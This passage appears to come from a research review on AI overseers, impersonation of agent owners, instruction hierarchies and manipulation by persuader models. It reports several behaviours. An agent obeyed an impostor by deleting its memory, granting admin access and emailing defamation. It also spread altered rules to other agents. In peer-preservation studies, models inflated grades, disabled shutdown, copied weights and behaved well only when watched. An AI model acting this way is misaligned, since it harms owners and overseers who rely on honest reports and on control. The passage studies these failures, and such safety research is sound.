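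Small models could also persuade much larger ones, which helps anyone who wants a cheap overseer but equally helps an attacker. The results depend heavily on the pair of models and the task. Smith and colleagues' reviewers likewise resisted a persuader in one workplace and gave in to it in another. A company should therefore test the exact overseer and target it plans to use, with both right and wrong messages.

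### Owners and impostors in a live deployment

Soffer and colleagues tested labels only on multiple-choice questions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when people lied to working agents about their identity. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents had their own email accounts, files and memory, and shared chat servers with their owners and others. Two of them, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four ran on Kimi K2.5. The study reports individual cases but doesn't measure how often each behaviour occurred.

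One researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where the two had already been talking, but accepted the false identity in a new private conversation, where it had no record of detecting it before. It then complied with orders to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. In a later test, an impostor got Ash to email its whole contact list a defamatory warning about a supposed attacker.

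Another researcher gained lasting control of Ash without posing as anyone. Ash agreed to follow a set of shared rules that the researcher could keep changing. Following the altered rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. It also passed the rules on to another agent without being asked.

The same deference made legitimate correction easy. A researcher had spent over an hour pressing Ash to make amends for a privacy breach, and Ash had promised to leave the server. When the real owner told it in one sentence that it could stay, Ash agreed at once. It would have deferred in the same way to an impostor it took for the owner.

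The agents refused in several other cases. One refused more than 14 attempts to override its limits with invented system commands, and remarked that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Agents also refused to forge an email's sender and to alter stored emails directly. In these cases the request itself looked wrong, so an agent could refuse without knowing who was asking. But an owner is entitled to order an agent's files deleted, so an agent given that order needs to know who is asking.

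Doug and Mira also rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was weaker than the outcome suggests. They asked the account that had supposedly been stolen and treated its reassurance as proof, although an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, even though both relied on the same account's answer.

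The most relevant case arose by chance. A researcher had asked both agents to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests fit a pattern of probing their systems. Mira answered, "I got comfortable with 'just this small thing' without noticing the pattern." She promised to refuse such requests from the researcher and asked their owner for guidance.

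In this case, one deployed agent apparently persuaded another, Mira, to be more careful by citing evidence from its own dealings with the same person. The two agents ran on the same model and had the same owner, so we can't tell whether the argument or trust in the speaker persuaded Mira. The message also came after Mira had moved the file, and the study doesn't report whether Mira kept its promise.

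Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't document every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. So these cases show what can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Ranked sources

Developers try to control which instructions a model defers to by ranking the sources of text in its context. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as the system prompt first, then the user, then tool output. Many systems add a developer level between the system and the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, and defaults that they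 can.

An overseer has no obvious place in this order. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current training covers fewer than five fixed levels, while agents read text from many more kinds of sources. According to Soffer and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines treat other agents' output as information rather than orders, but don't specify how much weight a model should give another agent that disagrees with it.

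In practice, whose correction a model accepts depends on how the harness delivers it. Meta's system adds its overseer's guidance to the target's context as a system reminder, which presumably gives the guidance some of the operator's authority. If the same words arrived as the output of a tool, the target should treat them only as information. An argument the target can check, such as "this database holds live records", could still persuade it, but a bare order to stop would carry no authority.

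Models follow these rankings unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The least consistent configuration followed the higher-ranked source in 32.9% of tests, and the most consistent did so in 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of tests, but followed the user over text from a tool in only 69.6%.

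The averages leave out differences that matter for an agent. When system rules conflicted with users' requests, models were worst at obeying rules about which tools they may call. When instructions came in text from tools, several models resisted unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or facts in a reply. Each test had only one user turn, so the results don't show whether a model still respects the ranking after a long run of doing something else.

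*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found even less uniformity among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the source made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. These tests used conflicts over format and style, so the results may not carry over to safety.

If a target model often ignores the ranking of its instruction sources and follows text from tools when it shouldn't, an overseer can change its behaviour without any official authority, but so can a malicious web page. A target that applies the ranking strictly is safer against the web page, but it responds to the overseer only if the operator has given the overseer a place in the ranking.

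### What a verified sender guarantees

A ranking only helps if each message comes from its apparent source. Authentication can establish this if the overseer signs each message and the harness checks the signature before passing the message on. Soffer and colleagues argue that this check has to happen outside the model, which can't verify an identity claim from text alone. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had to check signatures themselves, and at least one seems not to have done so.

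Suppose a target obeys every verified message and ignores all others. Let g be the share of good corrections that are verified and h the share of harmful messages that are. Then

selectivity = g − h

If the overseer signs all its corrections and attackers get 5% of their messages signed, selectivity is 95 percentage points. This is the best case for judging the speaker, because selectivity is far higher than any model achieved in the persuasion experiments and the target needs no judgement.

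But the calculation counts only attackers as harmful, and an honest overseer can also be wrong. A target that obeys every verified message accepts the overseer's mistakes along with its good corrections. Authentication doesn't make the overseer more accurate, and by the break-even formula for peers, obeying it helps only if it is more accurate than the target on the steps where it comments.

A valid signature doesn't show that the sender is still under its owner's control. Someone may have stolen the key, or the overseer may be repeating instructions from a hostile file without detecting that they are malicious. A genuine correction can also be out of date. Clinical advice seems to have misled some models in this way after new test results arrived. Ranking the overseer above the user makes each of these failures worse, because the target model then has less reason to object.

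A more careful design would let only verified overseers raise an objection. The target could have to pause when one objects, then check the evidence before changing what it is doing. An unnecessary pause does little harm in most tasks, but obeying a mistaken instruction to delete or overwrite something may do a lot. None of the studies here tested such a rule.

### A third model as adviser

A trusted speaker can also help by warning the target about somebody else. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) added another model, the warden, to conversations in which one model tried to steer a person or model towards a bad decision. The warden read the whole conversation but not anyone's private reasoning. After each message from the persuader, it could send a private note to the target alone or stay silent. It couldn't block anything, and the target made the final choice.

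In the human study, 120 people faced four decisions, such as whom to hire or whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. The persuader was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simulations then tested the same idea with models as targets in 14 scenarios. Both measured the target's decisions, which in most scenarios came at the end of the conversation. These decisions are closer to behaviour than quiz answers are, though they had no real consequences.

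| Target | Persuader succeeds, no warden | Persuader succeeds, with warden | Loss of good decisions with honest assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
| Models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

The last column shows results from conversations with an honest assistant that had no hidden goal, where the warden made people and models less likely to reach the right decision. It sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a job candidate's weaknesses for manipulation. Some of the harm was mild, since people who had doubts about sharing a folder often offered to send the particular files instead.

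Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. For models, the warden prevents 22.3 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 14.8 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of error matter equally, it does more good than harm only when at least 40% of conversations are manipulative. For people, the threshold is about 20%. If a bad decision does ten times as much damage as a spoiled good one, the threshold for models drops to about 6%. A warden therefore makes more sense for decisions about file access than for routine choices.

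Even a warden no more capable than the target helped in the simulations, cutting the persuader's success rate to 13.5%. A warden as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. The content of the warden's messages mattered more than its capability. When the warden could send only a fixed risk warning without an explanation, the persuader succeeded 23 percentage points more often than when the warden could send full messages. This fits the clinical study, where a rejection without reasons had no effect and a correction with reasons resolved most errors. Telling the target in its system prompt to be sceptical also helped, but less than several of the wardens did.

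Model targets followed the warden very closely, more so than people did. This may be partly because their system prompts described it as their security adviser. The study never included a dishonest or hijacked warden, so it doesn't show whether the targets followed it because of the reasons it gave or because of its role. If the role was enough, anyone who took over the warden would gain the same influence.

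Still, this is encouraging evidence that a trusted message can counter another model's persuasion as it happens. A warden could also protect an overseer from the agent it supervises. A natural test would use the reviewers in *Inter-Agent Influence*, which often approved faulty proposals after an agent argued for them.

### Whether an overseer would object at all

The discussion so far assumes that the overseer will speak up. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that frontier models sometimes protect other models from being shut down, a behaviour they call peer-preservation. For their full results, this section relies on two later accounts, Dietrich's *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) and an independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive*.

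In the experiments, a model had to grade another agent's work or manage the server that stored that agent's weights. Doing the task faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention peer-preservation, and that the model learned about its relationship with the peer from documents it found while working (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

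Some models gave failing work a passing grade. Others switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied the peer's weights to another server, or followed the rules only when they seemed to be being watched. Dietrich reports that every model tested did at least some of this, and that Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials with a peer it had reason to trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often called the shutdown unethical and openly refused the task, which an operator can at least see and respond to.

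The replication tested five of the models and found that, in most scenarios, they again protected a peer more if it had been a good collaborator. The size of the effect is less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more often and GPT-5.2 did so less often.

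The replication also swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI didn't differ significantly. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs as such. They may be reluctant to cause serious harm to any colleague with a good record, human or AI.

Dietrich proposes removing model names from everything a supervising model reads, but ran no experiment to test this. If the effect depends on the supervisor's shared history with the target and on what will happen to the target, hiding names would leave most of the cause in place. Using a supervisor with no record of working with the target, and keeping the consequences of a bad report out of its context, would probably help more.

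Peer-preservation also threatens honest reporting more directly than it threatens correction. A grade can trigger the other agent's shutdown, while a message such as "check which server you are on" only asks it to run one command. In the studies of live supervision, overseers wrote such messages readily, and their usual fault was interrupting too often. An overseer that protects its target might even correct it quietly instead of reporting it, leaving the operator unaware of a serious problem.

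Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could give an overseer the same unsafe trajectories and vary only whether it is told that a flagged agent will be left alone, restarted or permanently deleted. They could then compare how often the overseer writes to the agent, how often it tells a human, and whether either rate changes when the overseer and agent have worked well together before.
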